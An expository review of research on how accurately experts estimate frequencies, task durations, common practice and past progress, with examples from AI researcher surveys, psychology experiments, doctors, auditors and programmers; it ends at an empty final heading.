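# How accurately experts estimate past progress, task times and common practice in AI research

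## What experts are asked to estimate and how their answers are checked

Expert judgement means asking people who know a field to estimate numbers that nobody has measured, or whose measurements are hard to get. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for doing this, and it usually also records how unsure each person is. The best-known example in artificial intelligence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), collected answers from 2,778 researchers.

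Besides asking for forecasts, surveys of AI researchers ask about the field's past and present, and forecasters build on those answers. A judgement about something that has already happened is called a retrospective estimate. Its advantage over a forecast is that someone may be able to check it today.

### Five kinds of question

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, asked authors for "the probability (as a percentage) that this submission will be accepted". The question also gave the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%. This is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in a whole class of cases. Each author was forecasting whether one paper would be accepted rather than estimating a frequency, but if authors judge well, the average of thousands of such answers should be close to the true acceptance rate. Rastogi,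 Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, found a median answer of 70% in a year when the conference accepted 25.8%. The gap did not arise simply because optimistic authors were keener to reply, since 27% of the answers concerned papers that were accepted.

Experts are commonly asked to estimate how long a task will take. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers list tasks they planned to do and asked about each one, "if you didn't use any AI tools, how long would this take you?" They also asked how long it would take with AI tools. Timing the work can check only one of the two estimates for each task, because the programmer does the task only once.

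Experts are also asked to estimate common practice or opinion. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. They also asked them to predict what share of their colleagues would agree, which is known as asking a meta-question. One statement was that existing methods, with more data and computing power, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents predicted 47% agreement on average, and 17% agreed.

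For past progress, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers to split their years in an area into two halves and answer: "In which half was the rate of progress in your area higher?" Whether this question has a true answer depends on what counts as progress. If everyone takes it to mean scores on a standard test, their answers can be checked against those scores, but a respondent who counts new ideas as progress is answering a different question. AI Impacts acknowledged this difficulty in a neighbouring set of questions, where it called progress in AI capabilities "an imprecise concept" and invited respondents to use their own understanding of it.

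Answers to counterfactual questions are even harder to check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 349 technical workers how many months it would have taken to deliver work as valuable as last month's "if you had not had access to AI". Somebody might be able to look up the true value of a frequency, a duration, an opinion or a rate of past progress, but nobody has a record of how long that work would have taken without AI. It has to be inferred by comparison with people or tasks that did go without AI.

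Estimates of rates and estimates of counterfactuals often appear together and are easy to confuse. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relied on two METR figures about the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate (anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it), and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Someone with the right data and an agreed measure of progress could check the first figure, but the second depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, which no data series records.

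### Bias, noise and ranking

Estimates can be inaccurate in several ways. To tell these apart, suppose a reviewer estimates what share of submitted papers have each of five defects, and someone then counts the papers that have each one.

| Defect | Counted share | Reviewer's estimate | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a paper that does not exist | 3% | 6% | 2 |
| Test data mixed into the training data | 5% | 20% | 4 |
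| Wrong statistical test | 8% | 16% | 2 |
| Dead link to the code | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| No error bars | 20% | 40% | 2 |

The ratio in the right-hand column is 1 for a perfect answer and 2 for an answer that is twice the true value. Ratios suit these estimates better than differences because an error of three percentage points matters little when the true rate is 50% but a great deal when it is 3%.

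Bias is error in one direction. Here the five ratios multiply to 32, so the typical ratio is the fifth root of 32, which is 2. Noise is the scatter around that typical error. The reviewer's estimate was four times too high for the mixed-up test data and exactly right for the dead links, so knowing that this person typically doubles the true figure does not tell anyone how far off a given answer is. Ranking ability is getting the order right, even if the estimates themselves are too high or too low. The five defects make ten pairs, and the reviewer put seven of them in the right order.

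Halving every estimate gives 3, 10, 8, 5 and 20, which removes the bias. But the test-data figure is still twice the true value, the dead-link figure is now half what it should be, and the same three pairs are still in the wrong order. Bias is easy to correct if someone has measured it, but the correction doesn't remove noise or fix the ranking. A reviewer who exactly doubled every true figure would be as biased as this one but would rank the defects perfectly. An editor who only wanted to know which defect is most common could use that reviewer's answers without correction.

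Averaging many people's answers to the same question tends to cancel out the noise in them, and large surveys rely on this. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares, so adding respondents only makes the wrong average more precise.

Calibration is the match between how sure people say they are and how often the truth falls where they said it would. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) had 76 participants predict events on the Great Barrier Reef. They explain that if an expert states ranges with 80% confidence, 8 out of 10 should contain the truth. Organisers of expert panels turn this into a formal score. Suppose the invented reviewer claims 80% confidence in ranges that extend a quarter of the estimate either side. Only one of the five ranges, the one for dead links, contains the truth. Four should, so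 the reviewer is overconfident. The reviewer could avoid this by widening every range to run from a fifth of the estimate to double it. All five would then contain the truth, but the range for missing error bars would run from 8% to 80%, too wide to be much use. Hemming and colleagues call the narrowness of ranges informativeness, and note that experts often have to trade it against calibration.

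The NeurIPS answers show most of these faults. Overall, authors put their chances of acceptance nearly three times too high. Those who gave their paper a chance of 35% or less were quite well calibrated, but above that, Rastogi and colleagues found no relation between the stated chance and the outcome. Authors with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution, and the rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Random rankings would disagree half the time, so the authors had some ability to rank their papers. How much is hard to say, because co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with one another about as often, and reviewers' decisions are a noisy measure of merit.

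### Which yardsticks to trust

That last difficulty is general. An estimate can look bad because the thing beside it is bad, so it matters what the checker used.

The first kind of check compares an estimate with a log or record, such as a list of accepted papers or a time-stamped history of changes to a program. These give the actual value, and the person who made the estimate had no chance to adjust them afterwards. Their usual weakness is that they define the quantity differently from the person estimating it. Becker and colleagues told their programmers to count only active time, so two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours. Someone who remembers that job taking a week and someone who remembers it taking an afternoon may both be right. Who kept the log also matters. In that study, the programmers reported their own minutes, and the researchers had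 screen recordings for part of the work.

A randomised comparison comes next. The experimenter lets chance decide which tasks or people go with AI and which go without, so that the two groups differ otherwise only by luck. For a counterfactual question this is the best yardstick there is, because an ordinary record covers only what did happen. I would still be wrong to put it level with a log,

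## How memory produces a number: theories and laboratory experiments

Few people keep a tally of the papers they have reviewed or the experiments they have had to rerun, so when a survey asks how often something happens, most people have to work out an answer on the spot. For decades, psychologists have studied how people do this, mostly with everyday events and often with students. Their findings suggest which errors to expect from experts.

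### Three ways to answer "how often?"

Conrad, Brown and Cashman (1998), in *Strategies for Estimating Behavioural Frequency in Survey Interviews*, telephoned 106 Americans and asked how many times in the past month they had done ordinary things such as buying petrol, using a cash machine or eating ice cream. After each answer, the interviewer asked how the person had arrived at it.

For 27% of the answers above zero, people counted the events they remembered. One respondent recalled stopping for petrol that day, about ten days earlier and once when the tank was almost empty, which made three stops. For 36%, people multiplied a rate by the length of the period. Somebody who shops every Friday, for example, answers four for the month. Somebody who doesn't know the rate may work it out from a shorter period, and estimate eight trips to the cash machine in a month from two last week. For another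 18%, people turned a vague impression into a number. One respondent, who was buying a house, put the month's visits to the bank at eight because there had been "a lot" of them. The researchers could not classify most of the remaining answers.

People can be wrong about how they reached an answer, so the researchers also timed them. When people said they had counted, each extra event added about 0.84 seconds to their response time. When they said they had recalled a rate or gone by an impression, large numbers took no longer than small ones. These times are consistent with people's descriptions being broadly right.

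How people arrive at a number depends on the events. In the telephone survey, the average answer was 2.3 when people counted, 7.8 when they recalled a rate and 12.3 when they used an impression. Geeta Menon's 1993 experiments showed that people mainly count events that are irregular and easy to tell apart, and use rates more for routine ones. Scot Burton and Edward Blair found that people count less often as the number of events grows, and more often when they have longer to answer.

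Each route has its own errors. Counting tends to give too low a figure, because people forget more events than they invent or wrongly include from outside the period. When people multiply a rate, any error in the rate carries through the whole period, so a monthly estimate based on an unusually busy week will be too high. People also forget exceptions to a routine, and many multiply a weekly rate by four to get a monthly figure, which makes the answer 8% too low because an average month has about 4.35 weeks. Impressions are the most worrying, because the person has no relevant number in mind. Conrad and colleagues found that these answers were often multiples of five, and two people may turn the same impression, such as "pretty often", into different numbers.

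Higher answers suggest a better survey question only when people answer by counting, though survey designers sometimes assume they always do. A reviewer can probably count the papers with invented references that they saw last year. But if asked what share of all submissions lack error bars, the same reviewer will probably turn a general impression into a number, and a higher number may then be less accurate.

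### Events that move in time

To count the events in a period, people must also know whether each one fell inside it. Telescoping is remembering an event as more recent than it was or, less often, as more distant. In *Reports of Elapsed Time* (1990), Janellen Huttenlocher, Larry Hedges and Norman Bradburn argued that memory for dates is imprecise but unbiased. In their model, the bias arises when people turn the memory into an answer.

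Events seem more recent than they were partly because the question sets a limit. Suppose a survey asks about the last 60 days, and an event happened 55 days ago. People are equally likely to remember it as 45, 55 or 65 days old. Those who remember 65 know this is outside the period, so they say 60. The average answer is then about 53 days, so the event seems more recent even though the memories were right on average. People also round to familiar values such as a week, a fortnight or a month. These values are further apart for longer periods, so rounded answers are less exact for distant events.

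Memory for dates gets vaguer with time, which can inflate counts. Suppose a reviewer who handles two papers a month is asked how many came in over the past year. The reviewer remembers a tenth of the year's six oldest papers as arriving before the year began, and a fifth of the six papers from the three months before it as arriving during the year. This removes 0.6 papers from the count and adds 1.2, raising it from 24 to 24.6. Forgetting usually outweighs this effect, so counts still tend to be too low.

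### Availability

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a short cut they called the availability heuristic. It generally works because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but estimates go wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In their best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and K is twice as common there. But it is easier to think of words that begin with K than words with K in third place, such as "ask", and 105 of the 152 people chose the first position for most of the letters. For each letter, the median estimate was that it came first twice as often as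 third. Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Tversky and Kahneman also mention an earlier study in which six editors of a student publication judged pairs of letters from their own writing. All six were biased towards the beginnings of words, and they thought more words began with "re" than ended with it.

In another of their experiments, people heard a list of names and then judged whether it held more men or more women. One version had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. According to the summary in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances* (Lewandowsky and Smith, 1983), people judged the more famous names to be more numerous and also recalled more of them.

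FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records that a large 2016 project successfully repeated the letter result with about 2,900 participants. It is less clear what the result proves, because twelve of the twenty consonants in English are more common in first place than in third, and Tversky and Kahneman picked five of the eight exceptions. Somebody who knew that most consonants are more common in first place, and guessed accordingly, would get all five wrong even if they had no trouble recalling words.

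Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, tested 13 German letters, including vowels. Some of the 13 come mostly first in words and others mostly second. When asked to produce words with each letter in each position, people typically produced at least as many with the letter first as second. This was true for every letter, even C, which comes first only 10% of the time. If people had judged frequency by recalling words, their estimates would have shown the same error. Instead, their estimates closely followed the true order, though they were too high for low proportions and too low for high ones.

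"How easily examples come to mind" can mean either how many examples a person recalls or how easy recall feels. Later researchers tested the effect of the feeling by asking some people to list a few examples and others to list many, which is harder. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, can explain all 200 significant findings in one review of that work. The only preregistered replication fits that conclusion.

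The number of examples people can recall predicts their frequency judgments better than ease of recall does. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, asked German students which of two diseases or causes of death was more common, and tried to predict the share who would choose each. Predictions based on how many cases people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances were off by about 20 percentage points. Predictions based on how familiar the words were, which the study used as a stand-in for ease of recall, were off by about 27.

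### Rare things too high, common things too low

Causes of death are useful for this research because official statistics give the answers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people in Oregon about 41 of them. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed citizens in town, compared causes two at a time. In another, students estimated the yearly number of American deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told one group that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year. These are some of that group's average answers:

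| Cause of death | True deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The true figures in the table run from 2 to 738,000, but the estimates only from 379 to about 26,000. Estimates like these, pulled toward the middle, are regressive. A simple way to write the pattern is

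estimate = a × truth^b, with b below 1.

Suppose a is 3 and b is 0.5 (a square root), with the estimate and the true value both in percent. If 1% of papers follow a practice, the estimate is 3 × √1 = 3%, three times too high. If 64% follow it, the estimate is 3 × √64 = 24%, less than half the true value. The estimate is right only at 9%. If b were 1, every estimate would be wrong by the same factor. The smaller b is, the more alike the estimates become, though they stay in the right order as long as b is above zero.

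Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted this kind of formula to people's judgments of how many times more deaths one cause produced than another. For the League members b was 0.70, and the students' answers imply about 0.57. For estimates of single causes, the formula fitted better when b could vary, because estimates for the rarest causes hardly differed from one another. Whether an estimate is too high or too low also depends partly on the number people start from. A second group, which was told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates than the first group for 34 of the 41 causes.

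The formula leaves a lot unexplained. Stroke killed about 102,000 times as many people as botulism, and the students' line predicts an answer of about 1,000, but their average answer was 106. They also thought that car accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. The League members made much the same mistakes, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two groups' departures from the formula across the pairs.

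Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed many of these errors to availability. Suicide was more common than homicide, but the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, and people thought homicide was more common. The researchers warned 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements, but these students did no better than others who weren't warned.

Later evidence has weakened the newspaper explanation. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) combined the original data with later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic deaths too much attention in all three countries, but people overestimated them only in the 1978 data. Across the three datasets, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by a factor of five to seven. The regressive pattern is a separate finding, and it also appeared among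 the German students.

### How noise can produce the same pattern

Random error alone can produce a value of b below 1, so such a value may not reflect how people think. In a hypothetical set of 300 questions about how common various practices are, the true answer is 10% for 100 questions, 50% for another 100 and 90% for the rest. People give the right figure six times in ten and otherwise pick one of the other two at random.

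| True share | Answers of 10% | Answers of 50% | Answers of 90% | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 20 | 20 | 34% |
| 50% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 20 | 60 | 66% |
| **Average true share** | 34% | 50% | 66% | |

The rows show people overestimating rare practices and underestimating common ones, even though nobody in this example leans toward the middle. This happens because errors about a practice at either end of the range can only go toward the middle. If errors could go equally far in both directions everywhere, the row averages would be correct.

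Reading down the columns gives the opposite result. When people answer 10%, the true share averages 34%, so their low answers are too low, and their high answers are too high. Hertwig and colleagues found this reversal in their German estimates of causes of death. The two patterns were not perfect mirror images, so noise did not explain everything. But the researchers also used the scatter in people's estimates to predict how many would pick the wrong cause in each of 106 pairs, and these predictions correlated at 0.84 with the actual results.

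The right way to correct an estimate depends on whether it comes from a group or one person. If many people answer the same question and their average is 66%, the row for 90% gives the correction, and the figure should move outward, to 90%. If one person answers 90%, the column gives the correction, and the figure should move inward, to 66%. Applying the group correction to a single confident answer would make it worse. Even for a group, reversing the formula magnifies any remaining noise. With b at 0.5, if noise doubles the average, the corrected figure is four times too high.

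### Judging a field by one's contacts

Pachur found that the cases people could recall from their own social circles predicted their estimates in all three countries, even after allowing for the true figures. This is close to Mirta Galesic and colleagues' theory of social sampling, in which people judge how common a characteristic is in a population by recalling the people they know and seeing how many have it. In *Social Sampling Explains Apparent Biases in Judgments of Social Environments* (2012), Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp argued that people know their own circles fairly well, and that their errors about the population come from the ways those circles differ from it.

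Suppose 25% of a field uses some method, and a researcher has 20 contacts in the field, 12 of whom use it. The researcher counts correctly and gives 60% as the figure for the field, which is 2.4 times too high. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random draw of 20 people from the field would include 12 or more users less than once in a thousand times. A much more likely explanation is that the researcher also uses the method and met these people at workshops they all attended.

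A survey's estimate of how common a method is depends on who replies. Suppose 25 of a field's 100 researchers use the method, each researcher has 20 contacts, and 60% of each user's contacts are also users. The users then have 200 links to non-users, which make up 13% of the non-users' 1,500 links. Users will say 60% and non-users 13%, and the average over the whole field is exactly 25%. But if half the people who reply are users, the average rises to about 37%. It also rises if users have more contacts than non-users. The average is accurate only when the mix of respondents matches the field, and nobody can check that without already knowing how common the method is.

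Bursztyn and Yang (2021), in *Misperceptions about Others*, reviewed 79 papers on beliefs about other people and found that people's own views correlate with what they think others believe. We would expect this correlation if people judged others by sampling their contacts, but it would also appear if they simply assumed that others resemble them.

### Good memory, poor samples

A long tradition of research finds that people are rather good at judging frequency. Lynn Hasher and Rose Zacks argued from 1979 onwards that people automatically register how often things happen. In experiments on this, people see a list in which some words appear more often than others, and then say how often each appeared. They usually rank the words correctly by frequency, whether or not they expected the question. Hasher and Zacks later narrowed the claim to events that people pay attention to.

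Lichtenstein and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. When students compared how often common English words appear in print, b was 1.03, so their estimates did not flatten at all. When they compared the number of people in different occupations, b was 0.84. The researchers thought experience might explain the differences, since people read words all day, encounter occupations such as embalming and air traffic control less often, and have very little direct experience of death. They also noted that the first pair in the word and occupation tests had a large ratio, which may have encouraged large answers for later pairs.

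Hertwig and colleagues tested the idea directly. One model assumed that people know the true frequencies but shift them slightly toward the average. It predicted choices about as well as the model based on recalled cases, but it could never explain the 27% of pairs in which most people picked the rarer cause. The recall model explained most of those pairs but also predicted mistakes that people didn't make. They concluded that people probably switch between methods.

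If memory for frequency is often good, wrong estimates may come from what people have had a chance to see. Klaus Fiedler's *Beware of Samples!* (2000) argues that people can process the examples they meet quite accurately and still reach a wrong answer, because the examples are unrepresentative and people fail to allow for how they came across them. The researcher with 12 users among 20 contacts, for example, counted correctly. Pachur's results count somewhat against the claim that people fail to make this allowance, because people seem to have discounted what they had seen in the news. They may discount news reports more readily than what they see among their own acquaintances.

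People can also miss things that are in front of them. Conrad's *Frequency Estimation* describes experiments in which some participants saw a property next to each word ("spinach, green") and others saw only the word. The first group later estimated fairly accurately how often green things had come up. The second group did worse because they mostly recalled things that were not green. Someone who reads fifty papers without looking for error bars and is then asked how many lacked them is in the second group's position.

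### From students to experts

Some of these errors affect experts regardless of how much they know. A skewed set of contacts can bias a professor's estimate as well as a student's, and so can random error on a scale with upper and lower limits. Being well informed may also not be enough to make estimates accurate. The League members chose the more common cause of death 77% of the time, compared with 71% for students, but were not reliably better at estimating how many times more common it was. However, League members are not doctors or statisticians, and six student editors are a very small sample for drawing conclusions about professional editors.

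The experiments can't supply a value of b for experts, because it ranged from 0.57 to 1.03 even among students at a single university, depending on whether they were judging deaths or words. Laboratory tests also tend to use material that people have seen a few times and have no reason to care about, whereas an expert may have seen the same kind of case thousands of times and had to act on it. This experience should help most when the cases are easy to see. A reviewer who checks every paper for error bars has a fairly representative sample. But the reviewer finds out about test data leaking into training data only when somebody catches it, so more years of reviewing won't reveal the leaks that nobody caught.

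## Professionals' frequency estimates compared with records

Doctors, auditors and programmers see the same kinds of cases repeatedly, and their work leaves records. Researchers have checked practitioners' estimates of how often things happen against those records and published statistics. Practitioners were generally more accurate than lay people in studies that compared the two, but their estimates still tended to err in one direction.

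### How common doctors think diseases are

Christensen-Szalanski, Beck and colleagues (*Effects of expertise and experience on risk judgments*, 1983) asked 23 physicians and 93 undergraduates to judge the risk of death from several diseases and compared their answers with true death rates. The physicians were substantially more accurate than the students but still overestimated the risks, though in a different way. In both groups, estimates of a disease's risk were higher when respondents had encountered more people with it. The researchers concluded that experts and lay people may think in similar ways but make different errors because they see different cases.

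*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* found a smaller advantage for professional risk assessors. Experts and lay people both ranked causes of death well, but overestimated the chance of dying from a given condition. They also underestimated how much more likely one cause of death was than another, as the Oregon students did in 1978.

Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American primary-care practitioners. They included 290 residents (doctors still in training) and 202 attending physicians, who have finished it. Each read short descriptions of patients and gave the probability of disease before a test and after each possible result. A panel of physicians worked out the right answers from published studies. These are the median estimates:

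| Disease | When | Published evidence | Residents | Attending physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Before test | 25–42% | 80% | 85% |
| | After positive test | 46–65% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | Before test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 2% |
| | After positive test | 3–9% | 60% | 50% |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | Before test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 5% |
| | After positive test | 2–11% | 75% | 60% |
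| Urinary tract infection | Before test | 0–1% | 25% | 20% |
| | After positive test | 0–8.3% | 77.5% | 90% |

Every median is above the published range. The usual tendency to guess toward the middle of the scale does not fully explain this, because it would not raise an estimate for pneumonia from about a third to 80%. Experience helped a little for some conditions. Respondents who had finished training had practised for a median of 11 years, compared with 1.5 for residents, and attending physicians came closer on breast cancer and heart disease but did no better on pneumonia.

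Practitioners' median estimate of the probability of breast cancer after a positive mammogram was 50%, largely because their estimates before the test were already too high. The typical practitioner also multiplied the odds of cancer by about 44 after the positive result, while published studies support a figure between 13 and 33. But with the true pre-test probability of 0.25%, multiplying the odds by 44 would have given 10%, just above the published range for the probability after a positive test.

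Knowing the base rate might not have made the professionals' estimates accurate. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but also comes out positive for 5% of healthy people. The median answer for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people about 51 will test positive and one of them will be ill.

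The researchers had no data on the respondents' own patients, which is an important weakness in the study as a test of experience. Many respondents worked in academic practices, where patients may be sicker than those in the published studies, and Morgan and colleagues accept that this may have raised the estimates. This does little to explain the breast cancer answers, since the woman described had no symptoms or particular risk factors.

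### What doctors say about their own practice

*Clinician Awareness of Adherence to Hypertension Guidelines* compares clinicians' beliefs with data on their own patients. At three American medical centres for veterans, 86 primary-care clinicians estimated how well they followed guidelines on high blood pressure. The centres' databases covered six months and a median of 94 patients with high blood pressure per clinician. On average, the clinicians thought that 75% of these patients had prescriptions for the recommended drugs, but 67% did. They also thought that 68% had their blood pressure under control at the last visit, but 43% did.

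The correlation between clinicians' estimates and their actual results was 0.14 for blood pressure and 0.18 for drugs, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Subtracting 25 points from every blood pressure estimate would therefore correct the average but not show which clinicians were doing well. The clinicians with the worst results overestimated the most, but this may only be a consequence of the weak correlation, not a separate finding about poor doctors. For example, if every clinician answered 68%, one with 30% of patients under control would be 38 points too high and one with 68% would be exactly right.

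Clinicians often overestimate how closely they follow guidelines. *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) found ten studies that had measured the same practice both by asking clinicians and by a more objective method. Clinicians' own reports were higher in 87% of the 37 comparisons, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points.

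Adams and colleagues suspected that clinicians wanted to look good or told interviewers what they seemed to want to hear. They argued that ordinary memory errors should go in both directions, although they allowed that telescoping might push reports upward. Two of the five exceptions offer some support for their view, because they came from general practitioners who, the original researchers thought, did not know the guidelines and so could not have shaded their reports toward them. Researchers asked how often they follow good practice may likewise shade their answers toward what they know is recommended, a problem that doesn't arise with a question about the frequency of a disease.

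### Auditors and accounting errors

Auditors check companies' accounts, and knowing which errors are common helps them decide where to look. Alison Ashton's 1991 study of auditors' knowledge of error frequencies is a standard reference, but later writers interpret it differently. *Knowledge Structure and the Estimation of Conditional Probabilities in Audit Planning* (Nelson, Libby and Bonner, 1995) cites it as evidence that auditors learn these frequencies from experience. Others list it among studies in which experienced auditors performed no better than inexperienced ones. Both could be right if auditors learn mainly in their first years. *Determinants of Auditor Expertise* found that more experienced auditors did better on average across several tasks, but that specific knowledge and ability explained more of the differences in performance than experience did.

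Nelson and colleagues' own experiment shows how someone can learn how often things happen and then fail to use that knowledge. Experienced auditors mostly sort errors by what went wrong, such as a recorded sale that never happened, rather than by the part of the business where the error occurred, such as sales or purchasing. The researchers showed a series of errors to 47 auditors, who had about three years' experience on average, and controlled how often each kind of error appeared.

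When a question matched the auditors' way of sorting errors, for example what share of all the invented entries were in sales, their answers reflected the frequencies they had just seen. When the question was reversed, for example what share of the errors in sales were invented entries, their answers did not reflect those frequencies. Neither did the hours of checking they assigned when that task had the same reversed form. Yet the auditors could estimate the overall frequency of each kind of error, and of errors in each part of the business, equally well. Real audit plans usually go through the business part by part, so auditors usually face the harder, reversed form of the question.

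Frequency estimates also depend on when people learn the categories. In *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience*, Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) taught students one way of classifying errors and then showed them a series of examples. The students' estimates followed the actual frequencies more closely for the categories they had learned beforehand. Teaching them the other set of categories afterwards, with explanations, did not remove the difference. The word experiments with spinach and other green things gave a similar result. New auditors learn the main categories over several years, so some of their early experience may help little with later estimates.

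### Programmers and their own projects

Software projects keep unusually detailed records of who changed what and which changes repaired defects. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, asked Microsoft staff how far they agreed with 16 claims, most of them about what affects the number of defects in software, and received 564 replies. These are beliefs about causes, but a programmer can only learn them by noticing how often defects occur under different conditions. Respondents ranked personal experience first among six sources of their strongest opinions, and research papers fifth.

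One claim was that teams spread over several places produce code as good as teams in one place. People working on an operating system tended to disagree, while people working on a web service tended to agree. Each project had around 8,000 developers and at least 400,000 files, so Devanbu and colleagues could check the claim in both. They compared files written mostly by developers in one building, city, region or country with files whose authors were more scattered, controlling for size, number of changes, number of developers and how far one person dominated the work. Location made almost no difference in either project, so only the web-service staff were right about their own project.

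The operating-system staff may have remembered correctly. An earlier study at Microsoft found 15% more defects in programs written by people in several buildings, but the difference vanished once the researchers allowed for the number of developers. Someone could therefore have correctly noticed that scattered teams had more defects but misjudged the cause. Devanbu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the operating system began in one location and its staff were more comfortable working that way.

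This was a single claim, and the researchers chose it because the two projects disagreed so sharply about it. Across the other claims, the staff's overall level of agreement did not always match the strength of the evidence. Staff agreed most strongly that code reviews improve quality, a claim with some of the best evidence in the field. But they were least convinced that repairing defects is riskier than adding features, although earlier studies provide good evidence that repairs are risky.

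Later studies found little support for other popular beliefs. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction* (2019) reports that Tim Menzies and colleagues found no evidence in 171 industry projects that a bug becomes exponentially more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. Shrikanth (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, tested five old beliefs with data from 1,356 developers and found clear support for only one, that higher quality goes with higher productivity. The data came from 1995 to 2006, so they don't show whether the other four hold today.

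### When the record is wrong

Practitioners could object that the records are incomplete, because doctors sometimes do things without writing them down. Adams and colleagues give breast examinations as an example. Suppose doctors examine 70% of their patients and report this honestly, but record only 60% of those examinations. The charts will show 42%, and the doctors will seem to exaggerate by 28 percentage points. Missing notes on that scale could explain the whole typical gap.

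Poor records probably inflate the gap between self-reports and recorded practice in some studies, but they don't account for all of it. In three of the ten studies, trained observers or actors posing as patients recorded what clinicians and pharmacists did, so the results did not depend on the clinicians' notes. Self-reports were still significantly higher for 14 of the 19 practices in those studies. Missing notes are also unlikely to explain the blood pressure result, since the databases held the readings themselves.

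In auditing, incomplete records can make estimates look more accurate than they are. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) points out that most studies of accounting errors use auditors' files, which contain only the errors that auditors caught. In several experiments, researchers planted equal numbers of overstated and understated amounts in customers' accounts. Letters asking the customers to confirm what they owed turned up more of the overstatements than the understatements.

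Suppose a set of accounts contains 100 overstatements and 100 understatements, and auditors catch 60 of the overstatements and 20 of the understatements. Overstatements will then make up 75% of the errors in their files. An auditor with a perfect memory will also say 75%, and a researcher who compares that estimate with the files will report perfect accuracy, although the true figure is 50%. An expert's agreement with a record is evidence of little besides a good memory when the expert learned from the same cases that the record contains.

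### Conditions for accurate estimates

Weather forecasters are the usual example of experts who get probabilities right. Allan Murphy and Barbara Brown's 1985 work is among the studies that found them well calibrated. Calibration is a test of forecasts rather than memory, but forecasters need a good sense of how often rain follows given conditions to do well on it. They answer much the same question about the same area every day, and they soon find out whether it rained, whatever they predicted.

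Doctors often don't find out whether a diagnosis was right. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 551 of the 553 practitioners would have given antibiotics for pneumonia after a positive X-ray, and 401 would have done so even after a negative one. If a patient who never had pneumonia takes the antibiotics and recovers, the doctor may well count it as a cure. Years of such cases could leave an estimate of 80% unchanged. Auditors have a similar difficulty because nobody tells them about the errors they missed, and Bonner and colleagues note that supervisors' comments may come late or not specify the type of error.

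But many cases and quick results don't guarantee accurate estimates. The clinicians in the blood pressure study each had dozens of relevant patients and a reading available at the visit, yet their estimates were almost unrelated to their results. One possible reason is that forecasters commit to a number and later see how it compares with the weather, while clinicians see one reading at a time and may never add them up. Another is that the clinicians were judging their own performance, whereas forecasters aren't responsible for the weather. The NeurIPS authors, who learn whether each paper they submit is accepted, also judged their own work and were far too optimistic. The available studies can't separate these two explanations, but I expect both matter.

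Professionals who count their own cases accurately will still misjudge how common something is in their field if their cases are unusual. This is the most likely explanation for Christensen-Szalanski and colleagues' results, and it may also explain why two groups of Microsoft programmers reached opposite views. The auditing experiments also indicate that, to estimate accurately, people need to have noticed the relevant feature at the time, and that questions should use the categories in which people remember their cases.

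### Which conditions AI research meets

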